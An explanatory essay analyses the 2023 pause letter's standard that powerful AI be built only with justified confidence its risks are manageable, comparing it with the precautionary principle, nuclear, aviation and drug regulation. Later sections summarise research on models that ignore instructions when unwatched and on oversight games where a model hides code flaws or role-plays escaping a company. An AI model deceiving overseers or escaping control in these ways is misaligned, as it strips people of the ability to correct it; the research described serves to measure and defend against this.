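# The 2023 pause letter's demand that powerful AI be built only once its risks are shown to be manageable

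## What did the 2023 letter demand?

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter famous for asking AI companies to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months, which none of them agreed to do. The letter also set a general standard that people should develop powerful AI only once they have well-justified confidence that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. This standard has no end date, so it did not lapse when the six months ran out in September 2023.

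The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories had no part in the drafting, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became public on 29 March. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its newest language model, earlier that month, according to DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023).

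Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed the letter, as did at least three research scientists at DeepMind, who were in effect asking their own employer to stop. Musk was also the main funder of the Future of Life Institute, according to DW, which cited the EU's transparency register. On launch day, Kahn (2023) reported over 1,100 signatories in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The institute had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023 and 31,810 by 2026. The earliest counts may be inaccurate because the text leaked before the embargo lifted and people maliciously added names that did not belong.

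### The two sentences

The letter sets out the standard in two sentences of its second paragraph. It says that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and that their risks "will be manageable". It adds that the confidence has to be "well justified" and has to "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". The letter leaves almost every word of this standard open to interpretation.

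The pause covers systems more powerful than GPT-4, but the standard for building "powerful" AI has no such reference point, and Kahn noted on the first day that the letter doesn't define power. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute proposed measuring it by the total amount of computation used to train a model. That was workable in 2023. The institute's policy brief *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), published three weeks after the letter's date, cited an estimate that GPT-4 had taken about 700% more computation than the next closest model, so a threshold just above GPT-4 would have affected very few companies. But the institute also conceded in the brief that better chips and algorithms will reduce the resources a given system needs, which means a fixed threshold will catch less and less over time. It would be adequate for a six-month pause but poorly suited to a rule that never expires.

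The letter's standard covers when powerful AI may be "developed", so a company must be confident that a model's risks are manageable before it starts training the model. Training a large model takes months on thousands of specialised chips, and the company releases it later, if at all. A rule that covered only release would let the company train any model it liked, test it and keep the dangerous ones in-house. The drafters presumably applied the standard to training because they saw these systems as "digital minds" that nobody, including their makers, can understand, predict or reliably control. If they were right, a model might cause harm before any customer uses it. The rule would also be hard to follow, since a developer who cannot predict a model has little basis for confidence before training it.

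The Future of Life Institute's later proposals have not always kept to the letter's word "developed". In April 2023, the institute asked for a risk assessment before a company could get access to large amounts of computation, which is a check on training, but it made certification by outside auditors a condition of deployment. Russell, speaking to the World Economic Forum, described the request as a pause on "the development and release" of stronger models. The letter, which thousands of people signed, has the stricter wording.

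The letter requires that "we" be "confident" but doesn't specify who "we" are. The sentence just before the standard says that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", but not who should make them instead. "Confident" also can't sensibly mean certain. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio gave as one reason for signing that no expert can be absolutely certain that such tools could never serve catastrophic ends. If he thought anyone could ever meet the standard, he must have had something short of certainty in mind.

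"Well justified" means that the confidence has to rest on reasons an outsider could check, so a chief executive's optimism would not count. The letter comes closest to setting a required level of confidence two paragraphs later, where it calls for shared safety protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The footnote to that phrase cites the OECD's AI principles as legal precedent, but those principles contain a much weaker condition, that systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". A car, for example, meets the OECD condition because its risk of killing the driver is reasonable, but it is not safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

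The demand for "positive" effects goes beyond safety, since a system that did no harm and no good would fail it. Every useful technology has some bad effects and would fail a strict reading, so the sensible reading is that the good must outweigh the bad. That is still a very broad requirement, because the concerns in the same paragraph include propaganda, the automation of "all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones" and the replacement of human beings by nonhuman minds. Engineers can test whether a model helps with weapons design, but showing that its effects on work and politics will be good on balance requires forecasting how a whole society will respond, and engineers have no special skill at that.

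"Manageable" allows some risk to remain, as long as people can keep it under control. Whether they can depends on society as well as the model. The letter lists institutions its drafters thought missing in 2023, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm, and well-funded bodies to cope with economic and political disruption. On that view, a system that failed the standard one year could meet it a few years later without changing, because society had become better at handling it.

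The letter also demands more confidence the larger a system's potential effects. It says "effects" rather than "harms", so taken literally it sets a higher bar for a system with enormous promise because of that promise. By contrast, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* gives the great upside of artificial general intelligence (AGI, which OpenAI glosses as AI systems generally smarter than humans) as the reason society should not stop its development forever. The letter doesn't specify how much extra confidence a system with ten times the potential effects would need.

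### The pause and the standard

The letter's call for a pause was separate from its standard that powerful AI be built only once its risks are shown to be manageable, though people often treat the two as one demand. The letter called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write safety protocols. Other research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

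A pause of this kind ends after a set time, however little anyone has learned, whereas the standard can be met only with evidence that the risks are manageable. A lab could have observed the six-month pause and then violated the standard by resuming training with no new evidence. A lab that already had excellent evidence in April 2023 could have met the standard while breaking the pause.

Much of the early criticism was about the pause. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the head of Landing AI, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" in remarks that Kahn collected. He thought it was unworkable without government enforcement, and that it was bad innovation policy for governments to halt technologies they do not understand. These are serious objections to a moratorium, but they bear less directly on the standard, since a person could accept that developers need good evidence before they build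 and still think a six-month stop is a poor way to get it. Other critics attacked the letter's premise and wanted attention on harms that AI already causes.

The Future of Life Institute soon blurred the distinction between a six-month pause and one that would last until AI was shown to be safe. The letter had asked for "at least" six months, and the institute accepted in its FAQ that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Its April policy brief described a pause lasting "until they have protocols in place" to make systems safe beyond reasonable doubt, which made safety the condition for ending the pause and six months the minimum. When the six months expired, the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) carried a call for licences that developers could get only by proving their systems "safe, secure, and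 ethical". A year after the letter, the institute's executive director, Aguirre (2024), acknowledged in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and had if anything sped up. He wrote that humanity could still enjoy the benefits of AI, "But first we must make it safe", and did not ask for another six months.

### OpenAI's remark

The letter connects the standard to the pause with a quotation from OpenAI, which comes straight after the two sentences that set the standard. OpenAI had recently written that "At some point, it may be important to get independent review" before a developer starts to train future systems, and that the most advanced projects might agree to limit how fast they increase the computation behind new models. The drafters replied, "We agree. That point is now." The next paragraph begins with "Therefore" and calls for a pause.

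"Pause Giant AI Experiments" argues that nobody should build powerful AI without well-justified confidence that its risks are manageable. A leading developer accepts that the time will come for outside review before training. The letter argues that this time has come and that no such review exists, so training should stop while people set one up.

Quoting OpenAI is effective rhetoric because it makes the pause look like something OpenAI had half agreed to. But OpenAI wrote only that review "may" be important "at some point", which is a long way from a commitment. The letter added the claim that this point had arrived, based on the race between labs and GPT-4's closeness to human performance at general tasks. Review before training is also a weaker requirement than the letter's standard that powerful AI be built only once its risks are shown to be manageable. A reviewer could find the evidence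 of safety thin and have no power to stop the training.

The rest of OpenAI's statement shows a deeper disagreement with the letter. OpenAI favoured independent audits before it released new systems, and public standards for when a developer should halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. But its main safety strategy was to release a series of gradually stronger systems and learn from what happened, so that society would never face a situation with "one shot to get it right". Under this approach, developers gain confidence by building and deploying systems, whereas the letter required them to have it before they build. A supporter of the letter's standard can answer that experience with weaker systems counts as evidence about stronger ones, and to some extent it must. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the next system resembles the last, and the drafters thought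 the resemblance was poor. They wrote of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", where emergent capabilities are abilities that appear in larger models without anyone having planned for them.

### What the FAQ adds

Two days after the letter went public, the Future of Life Institute published an FAQ that clarified some points. The pause was for "a very small pool of actors". Its central purpose was to let companies that were racing each other coordinate on safer ways to proceed. The institute suspected that the companies would welcome this, since each feared falling behind if it slowed down alone.

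The FAQ also cites a precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had halted some of their own experiments over safety fears. At Asilomar they ruled out certain experiments and wrote rules for carrying out the rest, and the institute credits those rules with the progress in biotechnology that followed. Asilomar is a good precedent for a pause, but only a partial one for the letter's standard. In the institute's account, the scientists worked out which experiments they could do safely, without first having to establish that genetic engineering would be good for the world.

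The FAQ does not specify what test would show that the standard has been met, who would judge the result, or what level of confidence is required. The Future of Life Institute's April brief partly fills these gaps by proposing benchmarks for dangers such as weaponisation as tests, and accredited third-party auditors as judges. An auditor would grant a certificate only if the developer could demonstrate "appropriate measures" against risk and had disclosed any remaining risks "deemed tolerable". The brief does not specify who decides whether a risk is tolerable, or how much risk is too much.

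### The precautionary principle

In the FAQ, the institute's staff responded to people who think AGI is hype. They acknowledged that they might be wrong to expect it, but wrote that the implications would be profound if they were right. They wanted action even though AGI was only a possibility. Bengio used the usual name for this idea when he complained that companies were speeding up "at the expense of the precautionary principle".

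The precautionary principle, which developed in environmental policy, is a family of rules for acting on a threat of serious harm before the harm is scientifically certain. *Precautions & nature* counts twenty or more definitions, which range from harmlessly weak to very strong and are not all compatible. Two of them are the usual examples, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* confirms.

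The weaker version of the precautionary principle comes from the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under its Principle 15, a government facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective preventive measures. Suppose a factory wants to discharge a new solvent into a river, and early studies suggest, but do not prove, that the solvent could permanently wipe out the fish. A government that follows Rio cannot use the unsettled science as a reason to delay requiring a cheap filter. It can still decline to require an expensive filter, and it can let the discharge go ahead.

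The stronger version came six years later from 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists who met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. Their statement, which appears in the Science & Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment. It doesn't require the damage to be serious, and it doesn't mention cost. It also says that the "proponent of an activity" should bear the burden of proof, not the public. The proponent, such as a factory on a river, must therefore produce the studies and loses if they are inconclusive.

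The letter's standard clearly goes further than Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. A government can comply with Principle 15 while a developer trains a system that nobody understands, as long as officials don't use the uncertainty to justify delaying cost-effective safeguards. Under the letter's standard, that uncertainty is enough to stop the training. The standard also doesn't require the delay to be cost-effective, although people could lose a great deal from delaying powerful AI if its benefits are as large as the drafters themselves hoped.

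The Wingspread statement is much closer to the letter's standard, but the two differ. The letter's standard has no explicit burden of proof, though it implies one because a system can't be built without the required confidence. The institute later said explicitly that developers should have to prove safety. The letter's standard is looser in allowing risks that people can manage, whereas in the Science & Environmental Health Network's introduction to the Wingspread text, those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". It is stricter in requiring confidence that a system will do good, which proponents of an activity did not have to show under Wingspread. It also requires more confidence as the potential effects grow, while the Wingspread statement did not distinguish between a threat to one river and a threat to everybody.

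The Wingspread group set out a procedure for making decisions, which the 2023 letter mostly did not. The process had to be open, informed and democratic, and had to include the people affected and an examination of the alternatives, including doing nothing. The letter did propose an alternative, which was to make existing systems more accurate and easier to interpret. But it assigned the auditing to "independent outside experts". Although it objected to unelected tech leaders, it gave the public no part in deciding when confidence is high enough.

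## How much confidence is enough?

The letter leaves open how fast confidence should rise with a system's potential effects, and reasonable ways of deciding this give answers that differ by a factor of millions. A regulator could hold expected harm constant, so that a disaster a thousand times larger would have to be a thousand times less likely. It could instead set the same maximum probability of disaster for every system. Or it could follow the courts, which require stronger evidence when more is at stake.

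### Holding expected harm constant

Expected harm is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its size. A one-in-ten chance of killing ten people and a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand people both come to one expected death. Suppose society tolerates an expected harm of T from a project, and H people will die if the project fails. The probability of failure, p, then has to satisfy:

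p ≤ T / H

Say T is 0.001 expected deaths, so a thousand such projects would together kill one person on average. If failure would kill 1,000 people, its probability can be at most 0.001 divided by 1,000, or one in a million, so the developer has to be 99.9999% sure of avoiding it. If failure would kill all 8 billion people alive, the limit falls to 1.25 in ten trillion, and the developer has to be 99.9999999999875% sure.

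Physicists argued about this calculation long before the letter. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) applied it to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that the collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of strange matter that would convert everything around it into more of the same until it consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this couldn't happen. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or turning stars into strange matter at a noticeable rate.

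One group concluded that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year run was below 2 in 100 million. It called the experiments safe "beyond reasonable doubt", almost the same phrase that the letter later used for AI. Kent multiplied the figure by the world's population, then 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. He thought it clear that no government would have authorised the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. The figure was only an upper limit and the true risk was probably zero, so Kent wasn't claiming that the real risk was this high. He objected that physicists had presented the limit as reassuring by itself, when it was not. The group's leader called the multiplication "absurd".

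Kent then tried several values of T. Keeping the expected deaths from the experiment far below one required a probability of catastrophe far below 1.6 in ten billion. For a stricter value he turned to UK policy on nuclear waste, which did not accept more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. The same expected harm spread over 6 billion people gives a limit of roughly one in a thousand trillion per year. Finally he counted future generations. If 10 billion people at a time live for a century each over the next billion years, destroying the Earth would mean the loss of 10^17 lives, and the limit falls to one in 10^22 per year. The same formula produces all of these limits, but the strictest is more than a hundred billion times tighter than the loosest.

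The formula also leaves out benefits. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing you and your family. You would refuse, but you might agree if one of your family were bleeding to death and the hospital were on the other side. The tolerable risk depends on what people gain by taking it, so T can't be the same for every project. Kent accepted part of this objection, but he noted that people who would refuse to trade 120 lives for the collider's discoveries have already taken the discoveries into account. He added that societies normally treat one disaster with a thousand victims as at least as bad as a thousand separate deaths, and on that view T/H is an upper limit on the acceptable risk.

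A small T could rule out even an ordinary chatbot. A chatbot is unlikely to cause one big disaster, but it has many users, and the expected deaths from its small failures add up. If 100 million people use it and one of them dies each year after following its bad medical advice, it causes a thousand times the harm that a T of 0.001 allows. Nobody could sell cars or kitchen knives under that rule either. If the regulator instead tolerated ten deaths a year, the chatbot would pass easily. A developer of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks) would still have to keep the yearly chance of killing everyone below 1.25 in a billion.

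### A fixed ceiling

A regulator could avoid these calculations by setting one maximum probability of catastrophe for every system. Kent discusses a version of this idea in which a new artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risks people can't avoid. The largest such risk that scientists can estimate well is the impact of an asteroid ten kilometres wide, which happens about once every 100 million years. A developer would therefore have to keep the yearly risk from its AI below about one in 100 million.

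A ceiling on the risk of catastrophe is easy to state, and the maker of an ordinary chatbot could meet it easily by showing that the chatbot is too weak to cause a catastrophe. The maker of a superintelligence would have the much harder job of showing that a system able to cause a catastrophe almost certainly won't. However, a single ceiling would set the same limit for a system that could kill a thousand people as for one that could kill everyone, which conflicts with the letter's demand for more confidence when more is at stake.

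### The legal ladder

A standard of proof is how strong evidence must be before it settles a question. US courts have three main ones. Someone who sues over a broken contract has to show that their claim is more likely true than false. A state that wants to commit a person to a psychiatric hospital needs "clear and convincing" evidence, and a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. By analogy, the maker of a chatbot might only need to show that it will probably do more good than harm, while the maker of a superintelligence would have to prove safety beyond reasonable doubt.

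Legal standards of proof match the letter's wording best, but even the strictest, proof beyond reasonable doubt, is far too weak when the risk is extinction. Courts avoid putting a number on reasonable doubt, but people who do usually choose between 90% and 99% certainty. Even at 99%, the remaining 1% chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths. Courts can accept this standard because a wrongful conviction, though terrible, ruins only a few lives.

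A regulator could require proof beyond reasonable doubt that the risk is below a ceiling of, say, one in 100,000. This is probably the most sensible reading of the letter, which asks people to be "confident" that risks are "manageable" and so separates the size of the risk from the certainty about it. But the remaining doubt can push the overall risk far above the ceiling. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the developer's safety argument is wrong, and that the risk is 10% if it is. The overall risk is then at least 0.1%, a hundred times the ceiling. The regulator therefore has to count the chance that the argument is wrong as part of the risk.

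### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Governments already require proof of safety before they grant permission in several dangerous industries. The models for regulating AI in *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) include nuclear power and aviation. Medicine is another useful comparison because drug companies have to prove that their products benefit patients.

In 1938, after a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, Congress required drug makers to show that a drug is safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required drug makers to show that a drug works. The legal test is "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company has met it. The FDA weighs risks against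 benefits rather than applying a fixed limit on deaths, so it will approve a cancer drug with side effects that it would not accept in a headache pill.

The evidence comes from trials on people, which start small and expand if nothing goes badly wrong. The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials. A useless drug has about a one-in-40 chance of looking helpful by luck in a single trial, so its chance of passing both is about one in 1,600. That guarantee is weak compared with the T/H figures, but a bad drug harms only the people who take it, and the FDA can withdraw it.

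The safety rule had a clear success when Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used it to keep thalidomide off the US market. The effects of the 1962 rule are more disputed. Far fewer new drugs reached American patients in the following decade, and in 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman blamed the law and argued that it had harmed patients more than it helped them. His critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries.

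Aviation guidance comes closest to putting numbers on the letter's demand that confidence increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets stricter limits on how often an airliner's systems may fail when the failure would do more harm. A "major" failure, such as one that sharply increases the crew's workload, should happen at most once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure and once in a billion for a "catastrophic" one, which would normally destroy the aircraft.

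Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion from crash records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those accidents came from system faults, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that about 100 possible system faults could destroy an aircraft, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion per hour. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) cites a much looser US aviation limit, a fatality rate of one in 100,000 per hour, but that limit covers the overall outcome, not a single fault.

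Manufacturers kept introducing new airliners under these rules, and the United States went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major passenger-airline disaster. But the calculations depend on assumptions that can be wrong. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction in software that could push down the nose of its 737 MAX. Pilots failed to regain control in 2018 and again in 2019, and 346 people died.

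Nuclear power has the most explicit public goals. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, aims to keep the risk that an accident promptly kills someone living nearby below 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Americans have roughly a 5-in-10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal is about 5 in 10 million a year. Under a supporting benchmark, a reactor should suffer serious core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. These goals are separate from the legal test for a licence, which is vaguer and requires a reactor to provide "adequate protection" of the public.

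People often misstate the 0.1% goal when they apply it to AI. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a set of proposals first drawn up for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes it as a less than 0.1% chance that a reactor increases cancer risks for people living nearby. The 0.1% in the NRC's cancer goal is actually relative to people's existing risk of dying of cancer. Wasil and colleagues also leave out this comparison in their main text, though they explain it correctly in a footnote.

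*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes two methods that engineers combine to estimate how often a reactor core will fail. A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and works forwards to everything that might follow. Engineers fill in the branches with data on how often pumps, valves and power supplies break.

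The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five large ones suffered severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the benchmark, although Chernobyl's design could not have got a US licence. US utilities ordered almost no new reactors for decades after the late 1970s. Regulation made reactors more expensive, but so did high interest rates, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. Utilities burned coal and gas instead. A strict rule for one technology can therefore leave people exposed to a more dangerous one, since air pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

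None of these industries has had to set a limit for a failure that could kill everyone. An international standard for electronic safety systems that Wasil and colleagues describe puts any failure that causes multiple deaths in its top category, "catastrophic", so a bus crash that killed several people would be in the same category as human extinction.

### The "affirmative safety" proposal

Affirmative safety requires a developer to show that risk is below a set level, rather than requiring others to show danger. Wasil and colleagues proposed that regulators list the ways advanced AI could harm society and set an acceptable probability for each. Developers would then have to show that their work stays below every limit. The scheme covers only highly capable systems that threaten society as a whole, so it would not apply to the maker of an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

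Wasil and colleagues offered some limits as illustrations. They put the acceptable chance of an unexpected economic shock at one in 1,000 and the chance of misinformation that threatens democratic institutions at one in 10,000. They suggested one in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, major cyberattacks and a widespread loss of control over AI.

These limits get stricter as the harm gets worse, as the letter requires, but only slightly. A loss of control that might end in human extinction only has to be 100 times less likely than an economic shock. If it did kill everyone, a one-in-100,000 risk would mean 80,000 expected deaths, which is 80 million times what the T/H rule allows when T is 0.001. The gap shows how little the letter's wording settles about acceptable risk, though it doesn't prove that either figure is wrong.

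The limits also lack a unit. Aviation regulators measure risk per flight hour and nuclear regulators per year of operation, but Wasil and colleagues don't specify whether one in 100,000 applies to a model, a company or a year. If it applies to each model, and five companies each release four models a year, the combined risk from the 200 models released over ten years would be about 0.2%, or one in 500. To keep the total at one in 100,000, a regulator would have to divide it among all the models, much as aviation regulators divided theirs among the possible faults in an aircraft.

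Some AI researchers think the risk is far above any of these limits. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. He also said Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. His estimate is a personal judgement and isn't about one model, but it is 10,000 times the illustrative limit for a loss of control. A regulator who took it seriously could not treat the limit as a formality.

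Wasil and colleagues suggested several kinds of evidence that a developer could offer. One is the model's behavior in tests such as a "sandwiching" experiment, which simulates a future where no human fully understands the tasks a model is trained on. A novice helps train a model on a task the novice doesn't fully understand, and an expert then checks the result. If the model has learned to give the novice answers that merely sound right, the training method has failed.

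A model might behave well only while it detects that someone is watching, so Wasil and colleagues also wanted evidence about what happens inside it. They proposed giving developers a batch of models that all produce the same outputs, though some had learned to ignore instructions when nobody was checking. The developers would have to identify the deceptive ones by examining only the models' internal workings. Other evidence could come from mathematical guarantees built into a system's design, or from a company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

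The proposal describes well what a regulator might ask for, but it gives no way to turn these findings into a probability. A developer could pass every sandwiching test and still not know whether the chance of losing control was one in 100 or one in 100,000. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that research on the insides of models had not yet produced anything that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that formal guarantees for the most advanced systems were rare. Miotti, who also wants proof of safety before dangerous experiments, concedes that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". Developers have since begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, but these need the same missing evidence.

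### Calculating the chance of losing control

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) that companies building superintelligence must calculate the probability that people will lose control of it. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he added. He hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the political will for global safety rules.

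Tegmark and his co-authors call this probability the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly approved the first atomic bomb test in 1945 because the calculated chance that it would ignite the atmosphere was small enough. Accounts of Compton's limit differ by up to a factor of 90: Kent gives it as three in a million, Engels and colleagues as three in 100,000, and The Guardian as one in three million.

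Compton's estimate of the chance that the bomb test would ignite the atmosphere may never have had a basis. Kent found that the scientific analysis behind the test gave good physical reasons why the atmosphere wouldn't burn, but no probability. When he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. The physicists were right to rely on the physics, but their case is a poor model for AI because they had a well-tested theory and didn't need the percentage.

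Engels, Baek, Tegmark and a fourth author tried to show how someone could calculate the Compton constant. They studied scalable oversight, in which a weaker AI that people trust supervises a stronger one that they don't. They treated it as a contest between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. Both get Elo ratings, the scoring system that chess players use, and the Guard's chance of winning is:

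p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

Equal players win half the time each. A Guard rated 400 points lower in the game wins one time in 11, or about 9%.

They then had language models play four games. In Mafia, a party game, the villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them. In Debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker model has to pick the right one. In the coding game, one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it. The fourth is a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a fictional company. The team ran many matches and measured how skill at each game grows with a model's general ability.

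People could also supervise AI in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages with a 90% chance each give a 73% chance overall. "Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" calculates the chance of controlling a model 400 points stronger in general ability, using the number of stages that worked best in each game. Oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the coding game and 9.4% in the escape game. Even the Debate rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing at random.

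Tegmark told The Guardian that he had found a 90% probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The article doesn't explain how he got this figure, but it may have come from the games run by Engels and colleagues, where oversight fails about 90% of the time in two of the four. If so, it is a big leap, because the researchers told the models to act deceptively and didn't test whether a model would do so by itself. The flaws hidden in the code were also often obvious to humans. Engels and colleagues noted that an AI that can describe an escape in a role-play might not be able to carry one out, and they wanted more realistic tests before anyone used the method to estimate real risk. The experiment shows that people can study a probability of this kind, but a developer should not use 90%, or any other number from these games, in a licence application.

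The most useful part of the proposal may be its treatment of time. If people have to bring a new system under control at regular intervals, and one failure is permanent, even a small risk builds up. Engels and colleagues calculate a "half-life", the time until there is an even chance of having lost control:

half-life = interval × log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

If each new system carries a 10% risk and one arrives every month, the half-life is under seven months. If the risk is one in 100,000 per system, the half-life is about 5,800 years. A regulator could therefore make people safer by slowing the arrival of new systems as well as by reducing the risk from each one. This is one way a general standard and a pause could work together.

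### What the older industries have

Aviation and nuclear regulators can use small probabilities because they have long records of failures, such as how often a valve sticks. AI has incident databases, but Ziosi and colleagues note that reporting to them is voluntary. There is no data on how often superintelligent systems escape control, because nobody has built one. A clean record so far is weak evidence of safety. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, which exploded in 1986 after earlier flights had returned with damaged seals. NASA had taken the safe landings as reassurance, but the damage was a warning that engineers didn't understand the seals.

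Records are also more useful when designs stay the same. Airlines fly one type of aircraft for decades, so engineers can apply what they learn from a fault in one to thousands of others. AI companies replace their models every few months, and the new model may have abilities that the old one lacked, so test results soon go out of date. Ziosi and colleagues list keeping tests valid as models improve among the problems that researchers have not solved. Even a single model is hard to assess, because its abilities depend on the instructions people give it and the software they connect it to.

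Engineers can get by with less experience if they have a theory they trust. They can calculate how hot a reactor core will get without cooling water, so they don't need to melt reactors to find out. The collider physicists had very good theories, and they also had evidence from the Moon, which had survived 4.5 billion years of similar collisions. AI developers have no agreed theory that predicts what a model will do from how they trained it, and they have no comparable evidence from nature.

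The gap is smaller for some dangers than for others. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method for assessing cyberattack risk that breaks an attack into steps, estimates how often each step succeeds without AI, and uses test results to estimate how much a model would help. Researchers have applied it to nine types of cyber risk. For loss of control, they would have to rely mostly on expert opinion, and experts disagree. Engels and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the risk at 10% to 20%, while Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, considers it negligible.

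## Who would have to prove what, and to whom?

The letter's standard needs a burden of proof, which settles who must supply the evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive. These can be different parties, and a third usually judges whether the evidence is good enough. The letter implies that developers lose if the evidence is inconclusive, and it rules out "unelected tech leaders" as judges, but it doesn't specify who should do the research or who should judge it.

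### Splitting the burden

Under US law, the party that has to produce evidence often doesn't have to prove its case. The National Environmental Policy Act requires a federal agency that wants to build a dam to study the dam's effects and publish the results. The Act then lets the agency build the dam even if the results are bad, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1989. In a criminal trial, a defendant who pleads self-defence usually has to offer some evidence of it. The prosecutor then has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt, and loses if the jury is still unsure.

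A government could split the burden for AI in similar ways. It could pay a public institute to test new models and still refuse permission if the results were inconclusive. Or it could make the company run the tests but let it build the model unless a regulator proved it was dangerous. Most companies would prefer the second arrangement, even though they would pay for the tests, because inconclusive results would not stop them from building the model.

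Gathering evidence can be a heavy burden even if nobody has the power to refuse permission. By one count, federal agencies took an average of 3.4 years to finish a full environmental study. Developers replace AI models much sooner than that, so requiring an equally thorough study of each one would come close to a ban. The requirement would also favour large companies, which can afford compliance departments.

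### Developers have the information

One argument for putting the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk comes from a dispute over nuclear testing. In 1995 France announced it would resume underground tests on its atolls in the South Pacific. New Zealand feared that radioactive material would leak into the sea and asked the International Court of Justice to reopen a case it had brought in 1973 against French testing. The court refused by 12 votes to 3 because the 1973 case had concerned only tests in the atmosphere.

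Christopher Weeramantry, a Sri Lankan judge, dissented. He pointed out that a country complaining of irreversible environmental damage may struggle to prove its case, because the country causing the damage holds most of the information. France controlled the atolls and had the geological data, and New Zealand could hardly drill there itself. Weeramantry thought the precautionary principle had developed to deal with this difficulty. He also thought New Zealand had made a good enough initial case for the court to examine it.

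His reasoning applies fairly well to AI. A company that trains a model knows what data it used, what its own tests found and what went wrong along the way. An outsider who wants to prove that the model is dangerous may only be able to type questions into it. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI to PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals linked to cancer. A company that made them suppressed the evidence of harm, and public researchers caught up only decades later, when the chemicals were already in raincoats, food packaging and people's blood.

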